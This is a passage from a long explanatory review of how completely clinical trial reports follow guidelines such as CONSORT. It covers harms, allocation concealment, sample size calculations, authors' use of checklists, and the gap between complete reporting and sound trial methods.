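People who check manuscripts for complete reporting need some training, but they need not be senior experts. In the WebCONSORT trial, Hopewell and colleagues had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because they were not randomised trials, although the journals had clear instructions to include only trials. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that junior researchers, after training and with a CONSORT-based tool, spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals'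 usual process did.

Software could reduce the cost further. In 2019 four BioMed Central journals were piloting StatReviewer, a program that checks manuscripts against guidelines. Language models are much faster than people, but in the tests described earlier they often overlooked missing items. A journal could have a model draft the requests and a trained assistant confirm them, because confirming a suspected gap is quicker than searching for one.

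Even a model that found every gap might not improve published papers, since authors can ignore its feedback or respond to it badly. To test this, a journal would have to randomise manuscripts to automated feedback or ordinary review and have blinded assessors score the revised versions.

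## What stays missing: harms, allocation concealment and sample size

Overall adherence scores don't show people who check manuscripts where the gaps usually are. *A systematic scoping review of adherence to reporting guidelines in health care* (Samaan, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2013) collected 50 reviews of how well medical papers followed their guidelines and classed adherence as suboptimal in 86% of them. An overlapping team expected to find an improvement when it repeated the exercise with 124 reviews of 26,819 papers, but the figure was 87.9% (Jin, Sanger and colleagues, 2018, *Does the medical literature remain inadequately described despite having reporting guidelines*).

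These percentages don't measure whether reporting improved. Jin and colleagues defined suboptimal as anything below 100%, so a field could go from 40% to 90% completeness and still count as suboptimal. Taken literally, the definition would also mean that 15 of the reviews found perfect reporting, which is hard to believe. The team probably relied partly on each review's own verdict, and they acknowledge that reviewers used words like "inadequate" without a common definition.

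Both teams also associated fuller reporting with larger studies, drug trials, recent papers, and publication in high-impact journals or journals that endorse reporting guidelines. Jin and colleagues add having many authors or an epidemiologist on the team. Some of these associations are nearly circular. For example, Jin's list includes allocation concealment and sample size calculations, but describing these is itself part of what the CONSORT checklist counts as complete reporting.

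### Harms

The main CONSORT checklist long had a single item on harms, so in 2004 the CONSORT Group published an extension with ten. Under it, authors should report:

- which harms they looked for and how they defined them;
- how and when they collected the information, and how they decided whether the treatment was to blame;
- how many participants in each group withdrew because of harms;
- how many participants each harms analysis included, and the risk of each type of harm in each group.

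*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate list with changes to the main checklist. It reworded 13 CONSORT items, mostly to make clear that they apply to harms as well as benefits, and added three. Authors should now explain how they identified harms they had not planned to measure, give reasons for leaving any outcome out of the paper, and say so if they observed no harms.

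A trial can miss a harm by assessing patients at the wrong time. The blood thinner heparin can cause a dangerous clotting disorder, which appears 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. One trial looked for it on days 1 to 5 after surgery, and reviewers excluded that trial from a systematic review because the reaction would not have had time to develop. If the trial report had given only the number of cases, without the dates, readers could have found a low count reassuring.

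Junqueira and colleagues also advise against reporting only harms that affect, say, at least 5% of participants. In a trial with 200 people per group, that rule would leave out a harm that affected nine people on the drug and nobody on placebo.

Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, found seven reviews that had scored almost 800 trials against the 2004 extension. The share of trials that described how they collected harms ranged from 10% in a review of blood pressure drugs to 89% in a review of drug trials from six leading journals. Differences in scoring could account for much of this gap, though leading journals may well publish better reports. A review of epilepsy drug trials scored parts of the item separately and found that 76% of trials gave the timing of the assessments, 57% the method of collection and 33% the way they attributed harms to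 the treatment. At most 33% of these trials could pass if raters required all three parts, but at least 76% would pass if any one part were enough.

*Time to improve the reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials* (Junqueira, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) is the largest synthesis, combining 13 reviews. The table shows eight of the ten items.

| What the trial reports | Published by 2004 (552 trials) | Published after 2004 (up to 1,201 trials) |
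|---|---|---|
| Risk of each harm in each group | 49% | 69% |
| A balanced discussion of benefits and harms | 56% | 58% |
| Number of participants in the harms analyses | 42% | 54% |
| Withdrawals because of harms, by group | 45% | 53% |
| How harms information was collected | 45% | 44% |
| Harms looked for, with definitions | 29% | 40% |
| Plans for analysing harms | 37% | 31% |
| Subgroup analyses of harms | 9% | 13% |

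The low figure for subgroup analyses is not very worrying, since many trials have none to report. The contrast between results and methods matters more. Reporting of risks rose by 20 points, while reporting of how investigators collected the data and planned to analyse it did not improve. The paper's text mentions only one item that failed to improve, but its table shows two. The comparison is crude because the earlier and later trials came from different reviews covering different fields.

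Nearly half of the later trials also don't report withdrawals. Knowing that 12 of 100 people stopped taking a drug because it made them sick, compared with two of 100 who stopped taking the placebo, is often more useful to a patient than a long table of mild symptoms.

More recent reviews suggest that even the most prestigious journals still publish trials that don't explain how harms were assessed. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials from 2015–2016 in four such journals, in which 28% gave no details of how the investigators had collected harms and 89% did not state who had decided whether the drug was responsible. Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Inadequate Reporting of Harm From Randomized Clinical Trials in Top Medical Publications*, examined 175 placebo-controlled drug trials from 2022–2023 in five leading general journals. Of these, 71% did not mention how the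 investigators had collected data on patients' symptoms. The difference between 28% and 71% doesn't mean reporting got worse, because the second figure covers only symptoms, and a trial can describe its blood tests in detail without explaining whether anyone asked patients about headaches.

Small reviews that used the 2022 checklist found similar gaps. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that 24% of trials of cosmetic nose surgery fully defined their planned outcomes for both benefits and harms. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy* found that three of eight trials did so, and that the median trial met 50% of the checklist items. Most of those eight trials were published before the 2022 checklist, so they can't show whether it works.

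### Allocation concealment

Trials whose reports don't describe concealment tend to find larger effects, and poor concealment could cause this. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial enrols 200 patients, half of them severely ill. Severely ill patients have a 40% chance of dying, and the others have a 10% chance. If each group of 100 contains 50 severely ill patients, about 25 people will die in each. Now suppose a doctor who believes in the drug can see the next assignment, and times enrolment so that the drug group gets 40 severely ill patients and the placebo group gets 60. About 22 people will die on the drug and 28 on placebo, so a useless drug seems to prevent a fifth of deaths. A trial of 2,000 patients enrolled the same way would show the same difference in death rates, with a narrower confidence interval.

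A reader of the finished paper can't easily detect this. The table of patients' characteristics may show the imbalance if the investigators measured severity, but the doctor may have judged it by eye.

Describing sealed envelopes or a telephone service is not always enough either. Many trials randomise in blocks, such as four patients with two assigned to each treatment. If staff know the block size and can see which treatment patients get, then when the first two patients in a block get the drug, staff know that the next two will get the comparison treatment. Hopewell and colleagues cite a study of 179 unblinded trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion of the randomisation. Authors should therefore also report the block size and whether it varied.

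Reporting of allocation concealment has improved from a very low level. In older samples cited by Hopewell and colleagues, the method was missing from 89% of reports on rheumatoid arthritis trials, 44% of those in general medical journals and 48% of those in obstetrics and gynaecology journals. In the broader samples described earlier, 18% of reports described the method in 2000, and between 19% and 55% did so in the 2010s.

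Studies disagree partly because their raters required different amounts of detail. In the liver and digestive journals that Wang and colleagues examined, the share of trials describing concealment rose from 25% in 1998 to 62% in 2008, but these figures include partial descriptions. The mix of journals also matters because most trials appear in specialist journals, which reported concealment adequately less often than general medical journals in *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?*.

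Trial papers also report allocation concealment less clearly than they report other items. Rademaker and colleagues found that Cochrane reviewers had rated concealment "unclear" in 61% of 989 trials, compared with an average of 39% across all the items they rated and 24% for blinding of patients and staff. Protocols show that some trials concealed allocation properly without reporting it, but readers of the papers can't tell which ones.

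### Sample size

Most trial reports now state the planned sample size and mention a calculation behind it, but far fewer give enough information to repeat that calculation. In Wang's samples, the share of trials that reported the calculation at least partly rose from 47% to 78% over the ten years, while the share that reported it adequately rose from 13% to 28%.

For a trial that compares the average outcome in two equal groups, the usual formula is:

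n per group = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the investigators want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much participants differ. The two z values come from the normal distribution. With a two-sided significance level of 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96. With 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, z_β is 0.84.

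One of the examples of good reporting that Hopewell and colleagues reprint is a trial that measured physical activity with a motion sensor. The authors wanted to detect a difference of 2.1 units, roughly equal to an extra 10 to 15 minutes of brisk walking a day. They assumed a standard deviation of 5.3, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5.3² / 2.1² ≈ 100 per group

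The paper reports a sample size of 202, or 101 per group, which includes a standard small correction of one extra person per group. It then allows for 20% of participants dropping out and 20% not complying, which raises the total to 338. The calculation adds the two percentages, since 202 / 0.6 is about 337. Assuming instead that a fifth of the remaining participants would not comply gives 316, so the published choice is more cautious.

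Leaving out one of these numbers can make the check impossible:

| Missing from the report | Can a reader still check the 101 per group? |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | No. Some standard deviation will fit any sample size |
| Difference to detect | No, for the same reason |
| Power | Usually. The common alternative, 90%, would need about 135 per group |
| Significance level | Usually. A level of 1% would need about 150 per group |
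| Allowance for dropout | Yes, but not why the trial recruited 169 per group |

Readers can often guess the power and the significance level because nearly all trials use the same few values. The standard deviation has no conventional value, and assuming one that is too low can leave a trial with too few participants. If the true standard deviation in the activity trial were 7 instead of 5.3, 101 people per group would give a power of only 57%. Hopewell and colleagues quote a hip trial with an assumed standard deviation of 14 points. An interim check put it at 18, and the recruitment target rose from 120 participants to 214.

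When the outcome is an event such as death, the expected rate in the control group plays the same role. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 385 people per group, while a fall from 15% to 5% takes about 138. Readers therefore can't check the sample size if a report mentions only "a 10-point reduction".

In their classic 2009 survey of sample size calculations, Charles and colleagues examined trials from 2005 and 2006. About 19% did not adequately report what the investigators had assumed about the control group, according to *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*. Charles's team recalculated the sample size for the 157 articles that gave enough information, and in 47 (30%) their result differed from the published one by more than 10%.

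A 2021 study of eye trials, *Reporting of statistical sample size calculations in publications of trials*, had a worse result. Only 24 calculations were complete, and ten of those (about 9% of the publications reviewed) came within two participants per group of the recalculated figure. But for large trials, this margin is much stricter than Charles's. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, rounding a standard deviation of 5.34 to 5.3 would shift the answer by about 15 people and count as an error.

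The eye study also cites a broader sample of trials published in December 2014. About 40% gave enough information to recalculate the sample size. The median difference between the reported and recalculated sizes was zero, and half of the differences fell between −4.6% and 3%. So the arithmetic is usually close when authors give all the inputs. Missing inputs are the larger problem, and they can hide assumptions that a reader would have questioned.

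The inputs to a sample size calculation are often already missing from the trial protocol. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites two samples of protocols from 2016, of which 99% stated a sample size. The assumed outcome values appeared in 57% of one sample and 78% of the other. In the study of childhood cancer trials that compared anticipated and actual control outcomes, published reports mentioned a calculation for 76 of 107 research questions and gave the detailed inputs for 48. Many of those trials were old, though, and the ones with missing inputs tended to be the oldest.

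### Why some items stay missing

The results by item in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT)*, the writing-tool trial described earlier, help compare the possible explanations. The table combines the 197 manuscripts from both groups because the tool made little difference.

| Item | Adequately reported |
|---|---|
| Number of participants randomised to each group | 94% |
| Flow diagram | 86% |
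| How the sample size was determined | 82% |
| Sequence generation | 75% |
| Registration | 74% |
| Harms in each group | 69% |
| Allocation concealment | 59% |
| Main result for each group, with effect size and precision | 44% |
| Who was blinded | 41% |
| Funding and the role of funders | 34% |
| Where to find the protocol | 21% |

Authors may leave out a step because nobody took it. That must explain why some papers don't describe allocation concealment or a sample size calculation, since authors in the BMC journals told reviewers so. But it can't explain why papers leave out how investigators collected data on harms. Any trial that reports a number of headaches must have got it somehow, even if staff only wrote down what patients happened to mention.

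Authors may also prefer to leave out unfavourable information. Junqueira and colleagues report that more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs were missing from the published reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite comparisons of 150 trial reports with their protocols, in which many of the trials had changed a primary outcome and none of the reports mentioned the change. But this explanation doesn't fit the general pattern for harms well. An author who wanted a drug to look harmless would leave out the results before the methods, but trial reports include the risks of harms more often than the methods used to collect data on them. Authors could still omit the methods because they were casual enough to be embarrassing.

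The data fit better with the explanation that items with many parts are less often reported in full. Nearly all the items with low rates in the table combine several requirements. For funding, authors must name the source and describe what the funder did, and for the main result they must give figures for each group, an effect size and a confidence interval. Authors can report sequence generation in a stock phrase, and more than 90% of the trials that report an adequate method used a computer or a random number table. Scoring accounts for part of this difference, because a paper that gives two of three details gets no credit, but the third detail is still missing. In their 2021 overview, Junqueira and colleagues recommended that future checklists avoid items with several parts. The 2022 revision nevertheless has a single item that asks for complete definitions of primary and secondary outcomes,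 for both benefits and harms, including how and when investigators assessed them. Only 24% of the nose surgery trials met this item.

A drug trial can record hundreds of different adverse events, so lack of space is a reasonable excuse for an incomplete table, although journals can publish long tables online. Lack of space hardly justifies leaving out allocation concealment or the method of collecting harms, since each takes a sentence or two. Jin and colleagues list publication in a journal with a word limit among the factors associated with better reporting. This may only mean that prestigious journals tend to have limits, but it does not support the idea that short papers are the main cause of incomplete reporting.

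Authors may not know about an item or may misunderstand it. None of the 175 trials that Zheng and colleagues examined cited the harms extension, and few journals mention it in their instructions. Authors also confuse allocation concealment with blinding, so some probably think "double-blind" covers both. But ignorance may not be the main obstacle, since showing authors the checklist didn't clearly help. In the WebCONSORT trial, 64% of the manuscripts whose authors received the checklist described concealment, compared with 55% of the others, and 47% described blinding, compared with 35%. These gains could be due to chance, and reporting of harms didn't improve (67% with the checklist, 71% without).

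I think harms are poorly reported because investigators design trials around benefits. The main outcome has a definition, a schedule and an analysis plan before the first patient enrols, and authors can copy these into the paper. Harms often have none of these, so authors have little to copy. This would also explain why reporting of results improved while reporting of methods did not.

The items that have become routine usually call for one fact or a familiar format, and authors already have the information when they start writing. For example, 99% of protocols include a sample size. Registration gives each trial a number to report, and leading journals refuse trials without one. Editors can easily see whether a flow diagram is there, though the 86% in the table overstates usual practice because the website gave every author a diagram. Some items that are easy to report are still often missing.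 Only 21% of the manuscripts said where to find the protocol, which takes one line, perhaps because many trials had no public protocol and journals did not insist on one.

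## Do authors treat checklists as a formality?

Journals that require a completed checklist still receive and publish papers with many of these gaps. A common explanation is that authors treat the form as paperwork. This criticism combines four claims, and the evidence for them varies:

- Authors fill in the checklist after they have finished writing.
- They mark items as reported that are missing from the paper.
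- Nobody at the journal reads the form.
- Completing the form takes the place of thinking about what readers need.

### When authors fill in the form

*What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 interview and survey studies of researchers' experiences with reporting guidelines. Some researchers seemed to know a guideline only as a form to complete at submission, and some had never read the explanatory paper behind it. A version of the synthesis in Harwood's doctoral thesis, *What influences researchers when using reporting guidelines?*, quotes researchers calling the form "painful", "pedantic" and a "stupid exercise". Those who used a guideline early were more positive. While designing a study, one researcher completed SQUIRE, the guideline for work on improving health care, up to the methods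 section.

Researchers often used a guideline because a journal told them to or because they hoped it would help them publish. A few were more likely to comply if they thought the journal would enforce its policy, or if the journal was prestigious and they expected only one chance there. This is consistent with the results being better at the *Nature* journals than at *PLOS ONE*.

The synthesis shows that some authors treat the checklist as a formality, but not how many. Much of the material comes from optional comment boxes in surveys, where people with a grievance may be more likely to write. (All but one of the team are affiliated with the EQUATOR Network.)

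Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2021) studied what authors change when they complete a checklist after drafting a manuscript. They used GoodReports, a website that recommends a reporting guideline and lets authors fill in its checklist online. In a survey, 198 of 267 users (74%) said they had changed their manuscript after using the site. The team also compared drafts of 20 manuscripts from before the checklist was completed with the versions later submitted to *BMJ Open*. Only five had added anything to the methods section, and the average share of methods items reported rose from 57% to 60%. Authors added or improved 11 items in total, six of them in a single trial protocol.

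The survey and the comparison covered different people, and the assessors looked only at titles and methods sections, so authors may have made changes elsewhere. But only about 6% of the people who received the survey responded, and satisfied users were probably more likely to do so, so the 74% is likely too high for users in general.

Struthers and colleagues concluded that authors need guidance earlier, while they are writing. In a later trial, the team gave authors writing templates at that stage and found no clear benefit, so late completion of checklists may be only part of the problem. Only six of the 37 manuscripts in that trial came with a checklist, which suggests that authors rarely complete one unless a journal asks for it.

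### Whether the form matches the paper

Completed checklists can also be inaccurate. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) compared checklists with papers for 12 trials randomly selected from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE*, which publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, but none of their authors had used it. For the other six, the researchers checked six items that matter for judging bias, and only one paper matched its checklist on all six items.

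With six papers, the true share of accurate checklists could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The test was also strict, because it counted information as only partly consistent if it wasn't in the part of the paper named on the form. Still, the worst problems were in sequence generation and allocation concealment, two of the most important items.

In other samples, papers that came with a completed checklist still lacked much of the required information. In Blanco and colleagues' trial of expert checking at *BMJ Open*, all 24 manuscripts had a completed CONSORT checklist, but at submission they adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of eight core items. Papers submitted with an ARRIVE checklist in Hair and colleagues' test at *PLOS ONE* were also very incomplete. Neither result gives an error rate for the checklists, because an author can honestly write "not reported" beside a missing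 item.

*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018. Only 18 claimed to comply with ARRIVE, and none came close to full compliance. Three papers included a checklist, but these had inconsistencies. For example, information about the animals' health and welfare was missing or marked "not relevant".

Many of the mismatches look like misunderstandings. In one trial that Blanco, Biggane and colleagues checked, the trial's authors marked allocation concealment as reported. They explained that they made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one blindly for each participant, but not how they kept the assignment hidden until the participant had enrolled. An author who thinks the item is about randomness would tick it in good faith. Similarly, a study of SQUIRE found that users said they had fully applied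 one item, but their writing often didn't match what the developers meant by it.

Some authors also have a motive to tick every item. In the studies that Harwood and colleagues reviewed, researchers worried that an incomplete checklist would make their study look poor. One warned that questions which assume a step was taken may "force people to lie/mislead". An item's wording can also lead authors to leave information out. The blinding item in CONSORT 2010 began with "if done", and Blanco, Biggane and colleagues suggested deleting those words because authors might think they could skip the item if their trial was unblinded.

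Authors can be more candid on the checklist than in the paper. In a test of the revised ARRIVE guideline with 11 authors, some wrote on the checklist that they had not used randomisation or blinding, but left this out of the manuscript. If a journal publishes the checklist, readers can at least find the information there.

### Whether anyone at the journal reads it

One researcher in Harwood's synthesis called the required checklist "administrative busywork" and had never heard of an editor or reviewer questioning a claim to have met every STROBE item.

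Journal staff don't always notice when a checklist is missing. During the trial of expert checking, editors at *BMJ Open* sent four of 28 trial reports to reviewers without the required checklist. In the GoodReports study, the journal's staff noted a missing checklist for 10 of 69 submissions, while the researchers counted 16. Both results come from one journal, and others may be stricter or laxer. CONSORT developers Moher, Boutron and colleagues write in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* that it is unclear whether journal staff review every completed checklist, a random selection or none.

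A checklist that nobody reads may be worse than no checklist if editors take it as a sign that the reporting is complete. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues suggest requiring authors to update the page numbers on the checklist before publication, which would give editors a reason to look at it again.

In *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence* (Blanco, Hren and colleagues, 2019), editors generally thought that checking the form went beyond a peer reviewer's role, according to Blanco and colleagues' later summary. Some feared that reviewers who did it would comment less on a paper's importance, novelty and relevance. This is plausible because reviewers have limited time, but the survey recorded opinions and did not measure what reviewers wrote. Journals can avoid the problem by having trained staff check the form.

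The completed form is useful to someone who does check the paper. In the *BMJ Open* trial, the specialist used the authors' checklists to locate each item in the manuscript, though the trial can't show how much time this saved because he never worked without them. When he asked for missing details, authors supplied most of them, and all the authors invited to revise returned their manuscripts on time. They evidently already had much of the information when they submitted an incomplete paper with a completed checklist. For these items, the lack of checking seems to explain the gaps better than unwillingness to report.

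### Whether the form replaces thought

The claim that authors treat checklists as a formality is the hardest to test, and most of the evidence is anecdotal. Two SQUIRE users left out an item because they found it hard to understand. Another researcher said presenting guidance in small pieces made it hard to see the whole. Some experienced researchers were confident they already knew how to report a study, and one called the exercise "insulting for professionals".

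Other researchers found guidelines useful. A junior scientist said STROBE gave them the confidence to request missing information, and several people used guidelines to plan or design research. So checklists may also teach study design, but the interviews and surveys don't show whether the researchers' designs improved.

Using reporting guidelines to teach study design can also conflict with honest reporting. Some researchers wanted guidelines to recommend particular methods, while one called STROBE a "procedural straightjacket". If a guideline presents one method as best, authors who read it only at submission may be reluctant to admit they used a different one.

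### The length and number of checklists

Authors may also rush through checklists because there is too much to read. Mayo-Wilson points out that the 1996 CONSORT checklist fitted on half a page, while the detailed 2025 version runs to 12 pages and its SPIRIT counterpart to 24. The EQUATOR library lists 32 CONSORT extensions and 10 for SPIRIT. More than one extension applies to most trials, so authors typically have to consult four or five documents. Mayo-Wilson adds that CONSORT 2025 doesn't specify which items must appear in the main text and which can go in a supplement. (Mayo-Wilson is also an author of several of the extensions.)

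*From Checklists to Tools*, a 2015 *PLOS Medicine* editorial, supported checklists but suggested that some authors might already be reaching saturation. CONSORT had 10 extensions at the time.

The comparison with 1996 somewhat exaggerates how much more authors must report. Moher, Boutron and colleagues added bullet points from the explanatory paper to the 12-page version because a similar format had worked in COBWEB, the writing tool for students. The list itself has gained only eight items since 2001. Authors may need less effort to use a longer document that explains each item than a short one that doesn't.

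The number of extensions is harder to defend. In the *BMJ Open* trial, 19 of the 24 manuscripts needed at least one extension, and 18 needed the one for non-drug treatments. Editors weren't requesting that extension and authors weren't sending it, so the researchers dropped it from their assessment. If a large journal running a trial of CONSORT doesn't use an extension that applies to three quarters of the manuscripts, few authors are likely to seek it out.

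Users seem less bothered by length than the critics are. In the GoodReports survey, 70% of those who rated the site gave it at least 8 out of 10 for usefulness. The survey asked the others to explain their rating, and 62 of the 159 who did so said the checklist was too long. That is about 10% of everyone who gave a rating, although satisfied users couldn't tick that answer. Nearly as many found the checklist confusing (51) or not relevant to their work (50), and shortening it wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

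CONSORT's developers accept part of the criticism. They moved important items from several extensions, including the one for harms, into the main 2025 checklists. They plan to reduce the number of extensions and to ask anyone who proposes a new one to justify it. Moher, Boutron and colleagues concede that using a guideline may take authors slightly longer, but suggest that clearer manuscripts could save time later in publication. They give no measurements of either effect.

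### The redesigned EQUATOR guidance

In the thesis *Refining reporting guidelines using behaviour change theory*, Harwood (2024) used the findings on authors' experiences to redesign the guidance. According to the *Discussion* chapter, focus groups produced 128 ideas, and Harwood built 46 features into a prototype. It consisted of a new EQUATOR home page and a redesigned version of SRQR, the guideline for qualitative research.

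The UK EQUATOR Centre has since published redesigned guidance for other guidelines, including STARD, which now has a writing guide and a separate checklist. The centre worked with STARD's developers to clarify the language and add definitions and examples, without changing what authors should report. EQUATOR Network's *Frequently Asked Questions* also covers practical questions that authors had raised, such as how to keep a paper concise, what to write when an item doesn't apply, and how to respond if a reviewer asks them to delete the extra detail.

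The EQUATOR Network's *SRQR reporting guideline for writing qualitative research articles* tells authors to consult the full guidance while writing and complete the checklist afterwards. Under this advice, completing the checklist late is not a fault if authors have already used the guidance. The checklist then serves as a final check and a record for the journal.

The new pages stress benefits to the author, because researchers had said these motivated them more than benefits to others. One promised benefit is that following the guidance makes writing "easier and quicker". "Quicker" is doubtful, since researchers in the synthesis often complained about the time guidelines took, and Moher, Boutron and colleagues expect them to add a little time.

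Harwood tested the prototype with 11 authors in 2023, as described in *Refining the intervention*. Six had never heard of reporting guidelines. The participants first saw the top of the home page for five seconds and said what they thought the site was for. They then explored the site while thinking aloud. They tried two or three SRQR items in their own writing before a second interview, which nine completed.

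The interviews revealed 53 deficiencies in the site. Some participants thought it was about reading research or choosing methods, and others wanted to know who had made it and why they should trust it. The problems in the first five interviews were so similar that the team revised the site before continuing. The new heading was "Want help writing up research?", but some people still didn't understand the site's purpose in the first five seconds.

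This kind of test is good at finding confusing pages, but it can't show whether the redesign makes papers more complete. There was no comparison with the old guidance, and the person who built the site also ran the interviews. In slides for the talk *Making guidelines better*, Harwood planned a feasibility study for 2025 and an evaluation for 2026, with access, engagement, use, re-use and adherence as outcomes. Of these, only adherence could show whether papers became more complete.

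## Complete reporting is not the same as sound methods

Even an accurate, fully completed checklist shows only that the authors described what they did. What they did may still have been a poor way to test a treatment. Reporting and methods can therefore combine in four ways, as in these invented trials of one drug:

| | Full report | Thin report |
|---|---|---|
| Sound trial | A central telephone service assigned patients at random, and the authors explain how it worked | The same service assigned patients, but the authors write only "Patients were randomised" |
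| Flawed trial | Staff gave the drug to every second patient, and the authors write exactly that | Staff gave the drug to every second patient, but the authors write only "Patients were randomised" |

A reader who has only the thin reports can't tell the sound trial from the flawed one, because the wording is identical. With the full reports, the reader can trust one trial and discount the other. The researchers who disclosed that they used alternation deserve credit for their candour, but disclosing it doesn't make their trial more sound.

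Assessors sometimes mistake unsound methods for incomplete reporting. *An assessment of the quality of randomised controlled trials conducted in China* examined 307 papers, including 24 on trials that had assigned patients in the order of their visits. The assessors counted these 24 among the 199 papers whose method of randomisation was "not clear", although the method was clear and was bad because staff can predict the order.

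Some flaws are harder to spot, even in a full report. Clark, in a doctoral thesis on allocation concealment, found that trials with small blocks of varying size can be subverted if some blocks contain only two patients. A report of such a trial could describe the computer program, the block sizes and the sealed envelopes, and meet every item on randomisation, but the trial would still have this weakness.

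A report can also be complete but untrue. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, even if they stopped the treatment. The *CONSORT 2010* explanatory paper cites a check of 119 reports whose authors claimed to have done this. In 15 of them (13%), the authors had excluded patients or not analysed everyone as assigned. A rater who looks only for the claim would give all 119 reports credit.

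### What protocols and investigators reveal

To find out whether a poorly reported trial was soundly conducted, researchers need more than the published paper. In *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (2004), Soares, Daniels and colleagues compared 58 papers from the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of American and Canadian cancer centres, with the protocols of the 56 trials they reported. These were the group's published phase III trials (large, late-stage tests of a treatment) since its foundation in 1968. The group's statistical office then confirmed what the investigators had done.

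| Feature of the trial | Reported in the paper | Done, according to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | 24 of 58 (41%) | 58 (100%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 40 (69%) | 48 (83%) |
| Sample size calculation | 9 (16%) | 44 (76%) |
| Significance level set in advance | 6 (10%) | 44 (76%) |
| Account of dropouts | 53 (91%) | 53 (91%) |

All the trials used central randomisation, so a reader who assumed poor concealment in the 34 papers that didn't mention it would have been wrong about all of them. But about a quarter of the trials had no sample size calculation. Some of the evidence also depends on the group's own account. For four of the 44 calculations, Soares and colleagues found nothing in the paper or the protocol and relied on the statistical office, where two of them worked.

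This group was unusually likely to run good trials. Before a trial could start, its protocol went through several rounds of review, including one by the National Cancer Institute. Handoll (2004), in *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, replied that sound methods were to be expected from such an established and motivated group, and that other disciplines do worse. Soares and colleagues also warned that their sample might not be representative.

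An overlapping team later repeated the comparison on 429 phase III trials by eight cancer research groups sponsored by the same institute (Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues, 2012, *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials does not reflect the actual quality*). Again, the methods were much better than the papers suggested. The sample is more than seven times as large, but it comes from the same kind of organisation, so it doesn't answer Handoll's objection.

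Devereaux and colleagues (2004), in *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment*, contacted the investigators behind 105 trial reports and got answers about 98.

| Safeguard | Papers that did not report whether the trial had it | Share of those trials that had it, according to their authors |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 55% | 96% |
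| Blinded patients | 26% | 20% |
| Blinded care providers | 64% | 65% |
| Blinded data collectors | 84% | 65% |
| Blinded outcome assessors | 83% | 79% |
| Blinded data analysts | 96% | 50% |

Whether "not reported" means "not done" depends on the safeguard. Investigators whose papers didn't mention allocation concealment nearly always claimed to have used it. But when a paper didn't say whether patients were blinded, the patients had not been blinded in four out of five cases, perhaps because authors who go to the trouble of making a convincing placebo tend to mention it.

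These answers may be too favourable. The investigators knew which answer would reflect well on them, and some authors confuse allocation concealment with blinding. Protocols are a better check because investigators write them before they have a finished trial to defend. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols and the published reports* (2005) covers 102 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995. Concealment was unclear in 96 of the papers. Of the protocols for those 96 trials, 15 (16%) described adequate concealment, one described inadequate concealment, and 80 were also unclear. Under looser criteria, 83 papers were unclear, and 33 of their protocols (40%) described adequate concealment.

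The three studies seem to disagree about what happened in trials whose papers don't describe concealment:

| Trials | Papers unclear or silent | Of those, adequately concealed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | 34 of 58 | 100% | Protocols and the group's own records |
| Devereaux and colleagues | About 54 of 98 | 96% | Investigators' answers |
| Copenhagen protocols | 96 of 102 | 16%, with another 83% unclear | Protocols |

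But investigators can leave things out of a protocol too. The true share of Copenhagen trials that concealed allocation could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 80 unclear trials did, to 99%, if all of them did. These figures are compatible with what Devereaux's investigators claimed, but also with most of them having overstated what they did. Outside large research networks, a reader who finds no description of concealment can't safely assume that it did or didn't happen.

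Other attempts to look behind the paper have had less reassuring results. Soares and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Liberati, Himel and Chalmers, who compared papers on 63 breast cancer trials with information from the investigators and concluded that faulty reporting reflected faulty methods. More recently, Naci, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Design characteristics, risk of bias, and reporting of randomised controlled trials*, examined the main trials of new cancer drugs that the European regulator had approved. They used regulatory documents, registry records and protocols as well as papers. According to NIHR Bristol BRC's *Risk of bias in evidence underpinning approval of new cancer drugs raises* questions, the team judged 19 of the trials (49%) to be at high risk of bias because of how investigators had designed, conducted or analysed them. These trials supported applications to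 a drug regulator, so they were far better documented than most. (The team did not use clinical study reports, the long internal accounts that companies write, and these might have changed some of the judgements.)

### Whether fuller reports come from better trials

Many incompletely reported trials used sound methods, but better trials might still tend to have fuller reports. In *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (2002), Huwiler-Müntener, Jüni and colleagues scored 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials on a 25-item scale based on the first CONSORT. They then compared the methods of the trials with the lowest- and highest-scoring reports.

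| Method | 23 trials with low scores | 18 trials with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate allocation concealment | At most 1 | 8 (44%) |
| Appropriate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

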